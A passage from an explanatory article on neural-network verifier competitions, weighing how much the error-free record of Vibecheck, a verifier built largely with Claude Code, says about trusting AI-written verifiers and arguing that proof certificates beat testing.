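Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, makes the question of trust more pressing. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that they instructed an AI model instead of writing the code themselves. It scored just under 3% fewer points than α,β-CROWN, which university researchers have developed for years.

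Vibecheck had no incorrect results, while that year's version of nnenum, which the same two researchers also worked on, had 58. Bak first published nnenum before AI models could write verifiers. The comparison suggests that human authorship is a poor reason to trust a verifier, though it doesn't show that AI-written ones are safer. Experts also wrote auto_LiRPA and Marabou, and tests and comparisons with other tools revealed their false proofs.

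The clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Vibecheck returned 1,947 proofs, most of them for claims where nobody has found a counterexample, so the competition could not have caught an error in those. The informative problems are those with a counterexample that Vibecheck missed, because its proof code could have returned a false "proved" there. α,β-CROWN found 21 more counterexamples than Vibecheck, so there were at least 21 such problems, including at least six from SoundnessBench. Vibecheck did not return a false "proved" on any of them, but they are few compared with its 1,947 proofs.

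More tests with known answers would help, especially for layer types that few benchmarks include. The average-pooling bug, for example, went unnoticed until someone tested an unusual stride. But even thousands of passed tests can't prove that a verifier is sound, for the same reason that failed attacks can't prove that a network is robust. A certificate avoids this problem because it lets users check each proof separately.
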